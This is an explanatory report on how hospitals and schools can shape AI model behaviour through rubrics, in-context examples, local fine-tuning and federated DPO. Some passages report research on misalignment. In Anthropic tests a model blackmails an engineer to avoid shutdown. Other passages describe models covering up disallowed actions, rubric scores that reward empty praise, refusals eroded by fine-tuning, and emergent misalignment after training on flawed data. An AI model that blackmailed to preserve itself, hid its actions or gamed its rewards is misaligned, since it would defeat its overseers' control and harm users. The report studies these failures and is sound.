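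The tests put a model in a fictional job, gave it a goal and left it an unethical way to reach that goal. In one scenario, it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests. Training it on about 10,000 conversations that closely resembled the tests, in which the assistant always behaved well, reduced this only to 15%. The researchers then generated new answers with extra instructions that led the model to discuss its values, and deleted those instructions before training. The assistant made the same right choices but now explained them, and misbehaviour fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

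In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Training on three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit of misaligned behaviour. To make the data, Claude took one part of the constitution at a time, invented a dilemma and improved it, drafted a reply, and then rewrote the reply with that part of the constitution in view. When the researchers left out the final rewriting, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

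The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. This training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment on a smaller Claude model, the benefits of constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

A school could try the same thing with its child protection policy. A model could write conversations in which an invented teacher asks what to do about a pupil who never wants to go home, and revise each answer to fit the policy. The tutor might then learn why a pupil's mention of a warm library matters, as well as which phrases should trigger an alert. Kutasov and colleagues did not test this. They measured blackmail, sabotage and false accusations in Anthropic's own models, and they warn that other organisations may get different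 results. Their method also relies on a model that can already recognise a good answer when given the right principle, which it may not be able to do for an unusual combination of drugs and blood results.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), writing from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*, was less hopeful, saying that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so good results on the blackmail tests did not rule out bad behaviour in other situations.

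*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more favourable results. AI agents designed training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But each failure already had public benchmarks that the agents could optimise against. A hospital worried about missed kidney failure would first need to build such a benchmark, and it would need patients' records to check whether it was realistic.

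Lindsey's judgment is a general one, made in a statement of research priorities, so it does not override the experimental results. Training on principles can carry over to situations unlike those in training, but nobody can yet predict when it will. A hospital should measure whether the model behaves well on discharge notes, even if it scored perfectly on its developer's tests.

### Turning a rubric into a training signal

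Experts who cannot write thousands of answers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A judge, usually another AI model, then scores the model's answers against the rubric. The score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning or determine which answer in a preference pair is labeled as better. OpenAI's HealthBench uses such rubrics for testing.

Petukhova and colleagues built their training pairs from five criteria. A good reply had to be factually correct, show the student that there was a mistake, address the underlying misconception, withhold the final answer, and be clear. For each of 5,878 wrong solutions, GPT-5 wrote a good reply and GPT-4.1 produced five worse versions, one for each criterion.

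A small example shows how a rubric scores the fractions tutor. With *w*ᵢ points for criterion *i*, and *m*ᵢ equal to 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not, the score is the share of points earned:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose the tutor has three possible replies to the boy who thinks 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. It could ask whether halves and thirds are the same size, write "Nice try! What could you do next?", or explain the method and give him 5/6. The points here are invented, but the criteria follow the tutoring study.

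| Criterion | Points available | Asks about the pieces | "Nice try!" | Gives 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factually correct | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Shows there is a mistake | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Addresses the misconception | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Holds back the final answer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Clear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **11** | **11** | **6** | **9** |

The question about the pieces scores highest, as it should. If the school then decides that pupils are getting too many answers and raises the fourth criterion from 2 points to 8, the question still gets full marks, 17 out of 17. But "Nice try!" rises to 12, while the full explanation stays at 9. Whenever the tutor cannot find the best reply, training will now favour empty encouragement over an explanation. Somebody has to compare the replies' scores to notice this, because the rubric shows only the new number of points.

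Adak and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in a tutor that researchers trained with simulated students. The tutor gave away more solutions when it was rewarded for students solving the problem at once, but fewer students finished under stricter teaching rules. A model can easily learn from frequent scores for individual replies, but it can learn to earn them without teaching well.

The judge also makes errors. In a 2025 competition to predict human ratings of tutors' replies automatically, cited by Petukhova and colleagues, the best systems reached F1 scores of only about 0.58 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect. A good rating also isn't proof of learning. In the survey by Adak and colleagues, 87.5% of the studies assessed the quality of the teaching, but only 38.6% measured an outcome for the learner or the task.

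This rubric would also be inadequate for the girl who was locked out. A kind, clear and accurate reply that steered her back to her fraction problem could earn nearly full marks, because none of the five criteria concerns her safety. The school can add a criterion for disclosures of harm and give it more points than all the others together, but only after someone has anticipated a case like hers.

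Some of what good tutors do is hard to put into a rubric. In *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) learned the individual styles of 21 tutors from their real conversations with students. One tutor might offer emotional support and go step by step, while another tells the student to test a solution. The researchers used a variant of DPO to learn an adjustment to the model's internal activity, with each tutor's real reply as the preferred example and a typical generated reply as the rejected one. In the middle of conversations, an AI judge rated the adjusted replies closer to the tutor's style in 58.7% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. This is a small gain, and the judge came from a family of models whose ratings of tutoring have matched people's poorly. The experiment shows that real conversations contain something a general instruction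 to tutor well leaves out, but it doesn't show that pupils would learn more from it.

### Real records as examples in a prompt

Real cases used as examples in a prompt can expose private details, even though the model is not trained on them. A hospital might put four of last month's discharge records in its assistant's prompt because real records include oddities that experts forget to invent. Without training, the model's weights could not memorise the records, but the model would receive all four with every request and could include one patient's details in its advice for another.

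An attacker may also be able to tell whether a particular record is in the prompt, because models are more confident on examples they have just received (*Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning*, 2026). Telling the model to keep the examples secret does not solve the problem. *ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) audited such instructions along with stronger protections. The auditors flipped a coin to decide whether to hide a distinctive artificial record among the examples, then used a question designed to reveal whether it was there. Their accuracy measured the leak, from 50% if they learned nothing to 100% if the protection failed completely. Existing methods either leaked the information or severely damaged the model's performance. The test was deliberately harsh, because the auditors designed both the record and the question. An ordinary patient would find it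 harder to extract anything, but a hospital cannot assume that none of its users will attempt an attack.

The stronger protections rely on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result. The privacy budget, ε, sets this limit, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Some methods create artificial examples under this limit or add noise to the examples' labels. Others split the records among several prompts and combine the answers, so that no single record has much influence.

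Joo, Koh and Jung (2025), in *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning*, used the last approach with the help of public examples. Their system works in three steps:

1. It divides private and public examples into small groups and puts each group in a separate prompt with the user's question. The model writes one answer per prompt.
2. It groups answers with similar meanings and adds noise, so that one private record can barely change the groups. It then represents each large group by an answer that came from public examples.
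3. The model picks the best of these public answers, with one more public example as a guide.

The private records influence which answers reach the last step, but no text written from them reaches the user. Joo and colleagues tested this system on 100 questions from an online doctor service, with GPT-4o scoring the replies from 1 to 5. Under strong privacy protection (ε = 1), the private records added little that public ones could not supply. The protected system scored 2.82, close to the 2.86 for four unprotected private examples, but four public examples from a different website scored 2.75 with no private records. The protected system also had public examples from the same website as the private ones, which may explain part of its small lead, and it did worse than the four public examples on two measures of word overlap. With weaker protection (ε = 8), its score rose to 3.11.

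Privacy loss also grows with use, because each answer reveals a little more about the same records. By the simplest accounting, fifty answers at ε = 1 each add up to ε = 50, which is almost no privacy guarantee. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but a busy ward would still eventually use up a strict privacy budget.

None of this hides the records from the company that runs the model, because the prompts still contain them. A hospital that uses an outside provider therefore needs a contract that allows it to send the records. Unprotected examples are easiest to justify when the model runs inside the hospital and only staff who may already read those records see its drafts. Discharge advice goes to a patient who may not read them, so a clinician would have to check every draft for other patients' details.

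### What a checker can see

Written rules and invented examples are unusually easy to check. Parents can read the tutor's system prompt and argue that "never give the answer" is too strict. A regulator can read the hospital's rubric and ask why it has nothing on kidney function. If a rule in the prompt seems to cause a fault, the developer can delete it and run the same case again in minutes.

Training makes each of these jobs harder. LIMA's thousand examples come to about 750,000 tokens, which one determined person could read. The advice dataset in *Teaching Claude Why* is four times as long, so a checker would probably have to read only a sample. After fine-tuning, the developer cannot simply delete one example from the model and check how it behaves without it.

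Reading every rule and example does not reveal what their writers left out. Suppose the hospital's clinicians write a rule that sends a case to a doctor when creatinine rises sharply. A frail man with very little muscle may produce so little creatinine that his result looks normal while his kidneys are failing. If nobody thought of him when writing the rule, probably nobody included him in the test either. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in LIMA. One group of them wrote training prompts and another wrote test prompts, but the two groups had been in close contact and shared some assumptions.

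Training on cases close to a test can also make the test less informative. Kutasov and colleagues warn that it can lower the measured rate of misbehaviour without much improving behaviour in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A discharge assistant that passes every case written by the hospital's experts could have the same weakness, and the hospital would need real discharges, including many unusual ones, to find out.

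## What happens when one institution trains a model by itself?

Experts who write rules and invent examples will miss some cases, and a hospital's own files contain many of them. If the law lets the hospital use those files, it can train a model on them without sending any data out. To do this, it needs an open-weight model, which is one whose weights anyone can download, and a computer large enough to train it.

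### From download to ward

Memory usually limits which models a hospital can consider. Each weight normally takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes and one with 70 billion takes 140. The graphics processor (GPU) in a good workstation has about 48 gigabytes of memory. Hospitals therefore often use QLoRA, a variant of the adapter method that compresses the frozen weights to as little as half a byte each and trains an ordinary adapter beside them. The larger model then takes about 35 gigabytes, though training needs some additional memory.

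A general-purpose model may be a better starting point than one that already specialises in medicine. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support*, a 2025 benchmark study, found that general-purpose models tended to beat medical ones, particularly at answering questions.

In *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, Hou, Bert and colleagues (2025) describe how the radiation oncology department at University Hospital Erlangen in Germany trained its own model, starting with a general model of 8 billion parameters and 14,479 letters that the department's doctors had written between 2010 and 2023. Each training example paired the table at the top of a letter, which listed the patient's diagnoses, history and planned treatment, with the text the doctor wrote below it. The team left the names in because the letters stayed in the hospital. Training took 58 hours on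 a workstation with one or two 48-gigabyte GPUs (the paper gives both numbers), compared with the 1.3 million GPU hours Meta had spent on the original model.

Most hospitals can afford the equipment, but the staff may be harder to find. Somebody has to extract and clean the records, choose the training settings and notice when a run has gone wrong, and doctors have to spend time judging the results. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that many institutions lack such staff.

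The Erlangen model learned local habits that nobody had written down, including the clinic director's title. Like the doctors, it usually dated each consultation the day before the letter, but it used the Friday when that day was a Sunday. It also learned how one doctor wrote about consent. When this doctor's table listed a "recommended treatment", the model wrote that the patient wanted time to think, and when it listed a "planned treatment", the model wrote that the patient had agreed.

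Five physicians rated ten test letters on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 3.4 for usefulness but 2.9 for correctness. In the letter they rated lowest, the model wrote that a woman with rectal cancer had agreed to have radiation sources placed inside her body, and it listed her appointments, but she had refused the treatment. The same shortcut may have caused this error, because her table contained the word "planned", although only for an evaluation of the treatment. The model also made up a gynaecological examination.

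The table did not record her decision, and the model should have left a gap for the doctor to fill. Its training did little to teach this, because Erlangen used only finished letters, which show what a doctor wrote once everything was known. The discharge assistant would have the same problem. Thousands of completed discharge letters would teach it to complete letters, but for the 74-year-old woman with failing kidneys, it needs to stop and leave a gap. Preference pairs could teach it to do so, and a hospital could collect them by saving each draft that a clinician rejects together with the corrected version.

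Before release, the hospital has to test the model on records it kept out of training and decide who may use it. Erlangen planned a clinical trial through an intranet page, with a physician checking every letter. Some hospitals have gone further with models that run on their own computers. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) reports that University Hospital Bonn offers one to more than 10,000 employees.

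### What a smaller model costs

In December 2026, Yesil's *Small LLMs Fail Complex Hospital Tasks in Real-World Trial* warned hospitals that small local models "fall apart on complex clinical work". The warning was based on a study that Lausanne University Hospital published that September. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (Xu, Pythoud and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters on seven tasks, using the hospital's French-language records. The word "trial" overstates what the study did, since the models worked on old records and no patient's care depended on them. The researchers also did not train the models or give them any worked examples.

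The easiest task was finding a planted fact. The researchers hid two sentences about a purple dinosaur in discharge letters and asked what colour the dinosaur was, and the best model had an F1 score of 99.8 out of 100. Finding the side effects of cancer immunotherapy in 400 discharge letters was much harder, and the best score was 35. On ten neurology cases, three clinicians did not rate any model's diagnoses and treatment plans as satisfactory.

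In one task, which was almost the same as the discharge assistant's job, the models rewrote 14 discharge letters for patients, and two clinicians rated the results. They rated the diagnoses acceptable, the treatment plans and patient instructions poor, and the tone worse still. No model made the letters easier to read, as measured by a standard index of French readability.

These results don't show that small size was the cause, because Xu and colleagues ran no large model on the same records. The newest of their six models also dates from January 2025. Their clearest comparison points to training instead. At finding names, dates and other identifying details, the best of the six scored 34, while a much smaller language model that the hospital had trained on 3,010 of its own documents scored 94. One of the six, a medical model, gave every patient's name as "John Doe". The researchers suspect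 its safety training had taught it to avoid real names.

*Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* (Burn, Zwick and colleagues, 2026) compares training with model size more directly, at Cantonal Hospital Aarau, also in Switzerland. The team trained separate Mixtral 8×7B adapters for planned chemotherapy, acute heart disease and back pain, using 1,000 to 2,000 of the hospital's notes for each. Everything ran on two 48-gigabyte GPUs. Nine physicians then rated 150 generated notes on a scale from 9 to 45, without knowing which system had written them.

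| System | Median score |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B, no examples | 28 |
| Mixtral 8×7B, four examples in the prompt | 32 |
| Mixtral 8×7B, trained on the hospital's notes | 33 |
| Mixtral 8×22B, a larger model, four examples | 30 |

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model given four examples had a median score similar to the larger Mixtral's. Model size therefore made no difference here, and training on thousands of private notes raised the score by one point more than giving a model four well-chosen examples. That one-point difference is doubtful because the physicians agreed poorly with one another. Training had a clearer effect on style. Notes for simple cases scored about three points higher than notes for complex ones, whichever system wrote them. Burn and colleagues did not compare their model with the best commercial ones, so a hospital can't tell from this study how much quality it loses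 by using a local model.

### NYU Langone's Lang1

A large hospital group can build a model from scratch. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Lang1, which NYU Langone Health in New York trained on web pages and 80 billion tokens of its own clinical notes. Training the version with 1 billion parameters took about 30 days on 64 high-end GPUs, which the team estimates cost about $180,000.

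Lang1 predicts outcomes and does not draft advice. Its five tasks include predicting whether a patient will return within 30 days, how long a stay will last and whether an insurer will refuse to pay. The team measured accuracy by AUROC, which for readmission is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who came back than to one who did not, so guessing scores 50%. After fine-tuning on past cases with known outcomes, the 1-billion-parameter Lang1 beat a fine-tuned model 70 times its size by about 4 to 7 percentage points. Without fine-tuning, it scored close to 50%, even though it had been trained on millions of the hospital's notes.

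The result supports using small models for a narrow kind of question, where the hospital's files contain both the evidence and the answer. A readmission forecast could help the discharge assistant decide which cases to send to a clinician. But Lang1's AUROC for readmission was about 77%, so given one patient who was readmitted and one who wasn't, it would rank the wrong patient as higher risk nearly one time in four. A patient can also be unsafe to send home without being readmitted. The files record readmissions but not when the assistant should defer to a clinician.

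### A tutor trained on real lessons

Schools rarely hold anything like a hospital's archive of letters, because most teaching leaves no transcript. Polygence, an American company that pairs students with expert mentors for research projects, has more than 100,000 hours of recorded one-to-one sessions. It first spent months writing prompts for a GPT-4 tutor and decided that prompts could not make it as good as the company's human tutors. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) describes the model Polygence trained instead.

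Polygence told participants at the start of each call that it was recording, and excluded anyone who had opted out. It removed identifying details on its own servers. The paper gives the most detail on how it did this for tutors, whose profiles may be public. An outside service transcribed the audio, and the training ran on the platforms of outside providers, whose contracts forbid them to train their own models on the data. A hospital that had to keep all its data inside could not copy this arrangement, and a provider that had signed the teachers' union standard would be barred from doing the same with a district's lessons.

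To test the tutor, the company also trained a simulated student on the students' side of the transcripts. It compared tutors on six measures:

| Measure | Human tutors | Most untrained models | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's share of the words | About 30% | 5–15% | Roughly doubled |
| Words per tutor turn | 72 | 150–300 | Fell |
| Questions per turn that contains any | 1.5 | 3–4 | 1–2 |
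| Turns before the tutor wraps up | 150–160 | 30–80 | Rose by about 50% |
| Known facts about the student that the tutor uncovers | No directly comparable figure | 40–45% | Rose, but stayed far below 100% |
| Asks about coding skills before a coding project | Almost always | 50–80% | Rose |

TeachLM improved on all six measures, and fastest on the first four. Those four are also the easiest to improve without teaching well, since a tutor could let students talk more and still leave them confused. Perczel and colleagues concede that a model could do well on any of the six by following simple rules in its prompt. Their human testers were employees pretending to be students, and nobody measured learning. The project shows that real lessons contain habits, such as asking one question and waiting, that general training tends to remove. None of the measures concerns a pupil's safety, so the results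 offer little evidence about cases like that of the twelve-year-old who mentions her stepfather.

### Why harmless training can weaken safety

An institution that fine-tunes a downloaded model can accidentally weaken the developer's safety training. For example, if a hospital trains a model on discharge letters, nothing in that data teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, and many of the same weights affect both letter-writing and refusing. The model can therefore get better at writing letters while becoming less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and the hospital can't detect this from the training loss.

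*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) measured how further training affects the safety of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. After the researchers gave the model safety training, its rate of harmful answers was 3.3%. Further training on 16,000 chat conversations with summaries, a harmless task similar to writing discharge notes, raised the rate to 29.7%. A general collection of 52,000 instructions raised it to 32.3%. The rate rose most, to 69.7%, with the smallest dataset, 100 ordinary questions that called for lists, which are a common format for discharge advice.

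The team tried two remedies that mix safety examples into the new data. In the first, safety examples made up 3% of the two large datasets. This brought the rate down to 2.7% after training on the chat summaries, but only to 21.7% after training on the general instructions. The second remedy also attaches a secret phrase to the safety examples, and the operator later adds that phrase to every real request. It cut the rate after training on the general instructions to 3.7%. Neither remedy helped much with the 100 list questions, where the rate stayed above 50%.

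Safety training was also less durable when its examples resembled the new data, with a difference of up to 10 percentage points. A hospital would struggle to act on this because the developer has the safety examples, which Hsiung and colleagues advise keeping confidential, and the hospital has the letters, so neither can compare the two alone.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) propose in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that later training can easily overwrite a model's refusals because they have little connection to the meaning of the request. Models tend to refuse in stock phrases. Half of one Llama model's replies to harmful requests began with the same four words, "I cannot provide information", whereas the most common opening among its ordinary replies appeared in about 1% of them. In their experiments, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as it learned an unrelated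 fixed sentence.

Their remedy replaces the stock refusal with a reply that explains what is wrong with the particular request and offers a safer alternative. After safety training, a Mistral model answered 24% of harmful requests when trained with stock refusals and 11% when trained with explained ones. Further training on harmless data raised those rates to 87% and 70%. The improvement from explained refusals fits the finding in *Teaching Claude Why* that teaching a model reasons carries over better than teaching it correct behaviour alone, but a model that answers 70% of harmful requests is not safe.

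Both experiments used small models that the researchers had aligned themselves, and commercial developers' safety training may last longer. The test requests were also openly harmful, and such requests are a bigger concern for a tutor that any pupil can use than for an assistant that nurses use. On the ward, the worry is that training on letters may also make the model less likely to call a clinician. Neither team measured this, but a hospital can by running the same difficult discharges with and without the adapter.

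### When bad medical advice spreads

Training on wrong examples can remove a model's refusals, and it can also make the model behave badly on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were malicious. The effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The effect therefore depended on whether the answers looked deceptive, as well as on the flawed code.

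Training on bad medical advice can have the same effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained open models on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions became misaligned. The effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Training a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause it, so training only an adapter does not protect a hospital.

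Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared a model's internal activity before and after training on bad advice and found patterns that correspond to kinds of character. One of them, which they called a toxic persona, most strongly controlled the misalignment. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. On this account, the easiest way for a model to fit a large set of bad advice is to act like someone who gives bad advice, and such a character behaves badly elsewhere too. Training on only a few hundred good examples largely restored the model.

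Ordinary records are much less dangerous than these datasets, which consisted of bad answers by design. A hospital's letters contain some wrong doses and outdated advice among thousands of sound decisions. The risk is greater if a whole batch is wrong in the same way, for instance because a faulty export swapped patients' drug lists. The hospital would probably test the resulting model on discharge letters and might notice the wrong drugs. It would have no obvious reason to ask about money or power, so it should add some questions on those topics to its tests.

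### Who can check a model that never leaves

The hospital's staff are unusually well placed to check the model. They can read any training letter alongside the blood results and earlier notes that explain it. If the assistant starts to reassure patients with failing kidneys, staff can search for the training letters that caused this, remove them and retrain the model within days. They can also test each new version on last month's discharges and see which of those patients came back.

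These advantages help only if somebody uses them, and the people who check the model may be the ones who built it. Reading the drafts is not enough to check it. In Aarau, four physicians tried to tell the trained model's notes from notes by human doctors and were right 51.7% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. The Erlangen physicians caught the false consent because they could compare the generated letter with the original. A working ward has no original, so only a clinician who had spoken to the woman would know that the consent was false.

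People outside the hospital have much less evidence. Burn and colleagues published their code and prompts but not their notes, so an outsider can repeat the method on other data but can't confirm what happened in Aarau. Hou and colleagues warn that someone might extract private information from their model, since models can memorise training records. This is a reason to keep the weights inside too. If the weights stay inside, a regulator has to rely on the hospital's account or send an inspector. The developer of the base model doesn't learn that its safety training failed, and other hospitals download the same model without a warning.

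Some faults are local. *Creating Foundational AI Models for the Health System* describes how NYU Langone's earlier prediction model did worse when the group moved it from a Manhattan hospital to one in Brooklyn, where the patients were different, and how training on local records fixed the problem. But a fault in the base model will appear everywhere and may be too rare for any one site to recognise. Suppose the assistant misses one case of kidney failure in every 2,000 discharges. A hospital of Aarau's size has about 6,000 medical admissions a year, so it would have three such cases, probably under different doctors, and each could pass for an ordinary oversight. Twenty similar hospitals would have sixty, enough to show a pattern, but the evidence would be split across twenty separate archives.

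## How can several institutions train one model without sharing records?

If the twenty hospitals trained one discharge assistant together, clinicians at any of them could improve it with their corrections. Federated training allows this without merging the hospitals' archives, because each hospital sends out only changes to the shared model. The hospitals then need a rule for combining changes that conflict.

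### One round of federated training

The most common method is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which dates from 2017. It needs a server to coordinate the sites, and one of the hospitals or a university could run it. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models*, describe a round in four steps:

1. The server sends the current model to every site.
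2. Each site trains its copy on its own records.
3. Each site sends its new model weights back.
4. The server averages them, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

The average is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\theta_i^{(t)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{n_i}{n_1 + \dots + n_N}$$

where *N* is the number of sites, θᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ stands for the model weights that site *i* sends back in round *t*, *n*ᵢ is the number of training examples it holds, and *w*ᵢ is its share of the average. Some systems give every site the same share, 1/*N*, instead.

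The average is weighted by size because, if every site took a single training step on all its examples, the weighted average would equal the step a developer would take with all the records in one place. In practice, sites take many steps between rounds because each exchange is slow, so each site's copy of the model moves towards what fits its own records. The more the sites' records differ, the less the average resembles the result of pooled training.

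### Whose view of good care wins

Suppose three hospitals hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 preference pairs about discharge advice. Suppose also that raising one of the model's weights makes the assistant more likely to finish the advice itself and lowering it makes a referral to a clinician more likely, though a single weight rarely has such a clear effect. The hospitals each train the model on their own pairs and send back different changes to this weight.

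| Hospital | Preference pairs | Local change | Contribution, weighted by size | Contribution, weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 6,000 | +0.2 | +0.12 | +0.07 |
| Medium | 3,000 | +0.1 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Small | 1,000 | −0.8 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| **Shared model** | | | **+0.07** | **−0.17** |

Weighting by size produces an assistant that gives full advice more often, while equal weighting produces one that refers more cases to a clinician. The averaging rule therefore determines which view of good care the assistant follows, but the numbers don't show which view is right. The small hospital may treat mostly frail, elderly patients who need a clinician, or one unusually cautious doctor may have judged all 1,000 pairs. The number of pairs is also a poor guide to how much a hospital's opinion should count, because it depends on how much time the staff had to compare drafts.

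### Federated DPO

FedAvg works with any training loss, including DPO. *OpenFedLLM* (2024) introduced this combination as FedDPO. Each site computes the DPO loss from its own preference pairs, so the prompts, answers and judgments stay on site. To save bandwidth, the sites can train and send only an adapter. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar estimate that each site would send 280 gigabytes per round for a full 70-billion-parameter model, but only about 670 megabytes for an adapter to a 7-billion-parameter model.

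Averaging adapters introduces its own error, because an adapter changes the original weights by the product of two grids, *B* and *A*, and the average of several products generally differs from the product of the averages. In the simplest case, each grid is a single number. If one site sends *B* = 1 and *A* = 3, and another sends *B* = 3 and *A* = 1, each adapter changes the original weight by 3. A server that averages the two parts separately gets *B* = 2 and *A* = 2, which changes the weight by 4 instead of 3. Guo and colleagues describe a method called FLoRA that avoids this error by stacking the sites' grids instead of averaging them.

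Disagreement between the sites is harder to fix. Clinicians at one hospital may prefer the draft that refers the woman with failing kidneys, while clinicians at another prefer the complete draft. DPO then makes the first draft more likely and the second less likely at one site, and does the reverse at the other. The two changes largely cancel, so the shared model suits neither hospital.

### Reference drift

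DPO measures all progress against a frozen reference copy of the model. If two sites have different reference copies, they give the same answer from the same shared model different scores, *r*₁ and *r*₂. The shared model's own probability cancels when one is subtracted from the other, which leaves

$$r_1 - r_2 = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref},2}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref},1}(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose the shared model is twice as likely as the first hospital's reference copy to write the referral draft, but only as likely as the second hospital's, because the second hospital replaced its copy last week. With β at 0.3, the draft scores 0.21 at the first hospital and 0 at the second. The loss shows progress at the first hospital and none at the second, so the two train the shared model towards different targets even if their clinicians agree. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar call this reference drift and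 show that it can halt training in an extreme case.

The problem does not arise in the original FedDPO, because *OpenFedLLM* keeps one reference model fixed throughout. It could arise if a hospital joined late, updated its reference copy on its own schedule or fine-tuned its copy before joining. In the proposed remedy, Synchronized Reference Update, the server sends all institutions the current shared model every few rounds as their new reference.

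Jiang, Liu and Sarkar tested this on a model with 16 million parameters, using 120 public preference pairs and five simulated sites. After 50 rounds, pooled training reached a loss of about 0.42. Federated training reached 0.62 with shared reference updates, but stayed at 0.68 to 0.70 without them, close to DPO's starting loss of 0.69. The best distributed result, 0.55, came from a version without a server, in which each site exchanged models with its neighbours and kept its original reference copy. This tiny experiment is therefore at least as much evidence for leaving the reference unchanged as for updating it at every site at once.

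A fixed reference model is also safer, because DPO discourages the assistant from moving far from its reference. If the reference were updated several times, little would keep the assistant close to the model whose safety the developer originally tested.

The theory is also incomplete. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, 2026) gave the first analysis of how quickly DPO converges when the data is spread across sites. Convergence remains an open problem when the reference model is updated regularly or when only some sites take part in each round.

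### Training a judge instead of the assistant

FedDPO can make a model worse. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed an alternative called FedBis. The sites use FedAvg to train a selector, which picks the better of two answers to a prompt, and never train the main model themselves. The server then has the main model write several answers to prompts the server already holds, uses the selector to choose between them, and trains the main model on the resulting pairs with DPO.

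The first test simulated 53 sites, each holding one person's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, taken from a public dataset. An automatic judge then compared the models' new summaries with human-written ones.

| Training | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| FedDPO | 49.0% | 77.0% |
| FedBis, best selector | 86.7% | 91.9% |

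The figures measure how often the judge preferred the model's summary. Wu and colleagues suggest that FedDPO did badly because the sites' preference pairs contained answers unlike those the model would write. FedBis avoids this mismatch by applying the selector to the model's own answers. A hospital that collects judgments on its AI assistant's drafts might therefore have less trouble with FedDPO.

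The same paper introduced FedBiscuit for sites that disagree. It trains three or five selectors, assigns each site to the one that best predicts its judgments, and takes a majority vote among the selectors. The groups must be nearly equal in size, so some sites get a selector that suits them less well. A group with unusual preferences is also outvoted whenever the others agree, so FedBiscuit would not necessarily protect the small hospital in the example.

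A single selector usually did better on the summaries, perhaps because the people who judged them had met regularly to agree on standards. Hospitals that follow the same discharge guidelines may therefore need only one selector. On general questions, with 200 simulated sites, FedBiscuit did better for the larger model, but that model's answers beat GPT-4's in only 5.6% of comparisons, up from 4.8% without this training.

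FedBis lets an auditor read every pair used in the final round of DPO without opening a patient's record, because the pairs are made from the server's prompts and the model's answers. But an auditor who disagrees with one of the selector's choices cannot read the private judgments behind it. The server also needs prompts that resemble the real task, and realistic patient notes for a discharge assistant are harder to find than Reddit posts.

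In *Replacing Parameters with Preferences*, by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), each site trains and uploads its own reward model, and a small routing model learns which one to use for each question, instead of averaging the sites' judgments. Sites can therefore use reward models of different designs. Every site also downloads all the others' reward models, so a hospital would have to give its partners a model trained on its clinicians' private judgments. The tests used public benchmarks and models that answer questions about images.

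### Reinforcement learning at each site

The sites can also run the full reinforcement learning process themselves. In *FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2025), each site has its own reward, which combines a general measure of quality with local human feedback. Each site trains its copy of the main model to earn that reward and sends the resulting changes to the server, which combines them, giving each site equal weight.

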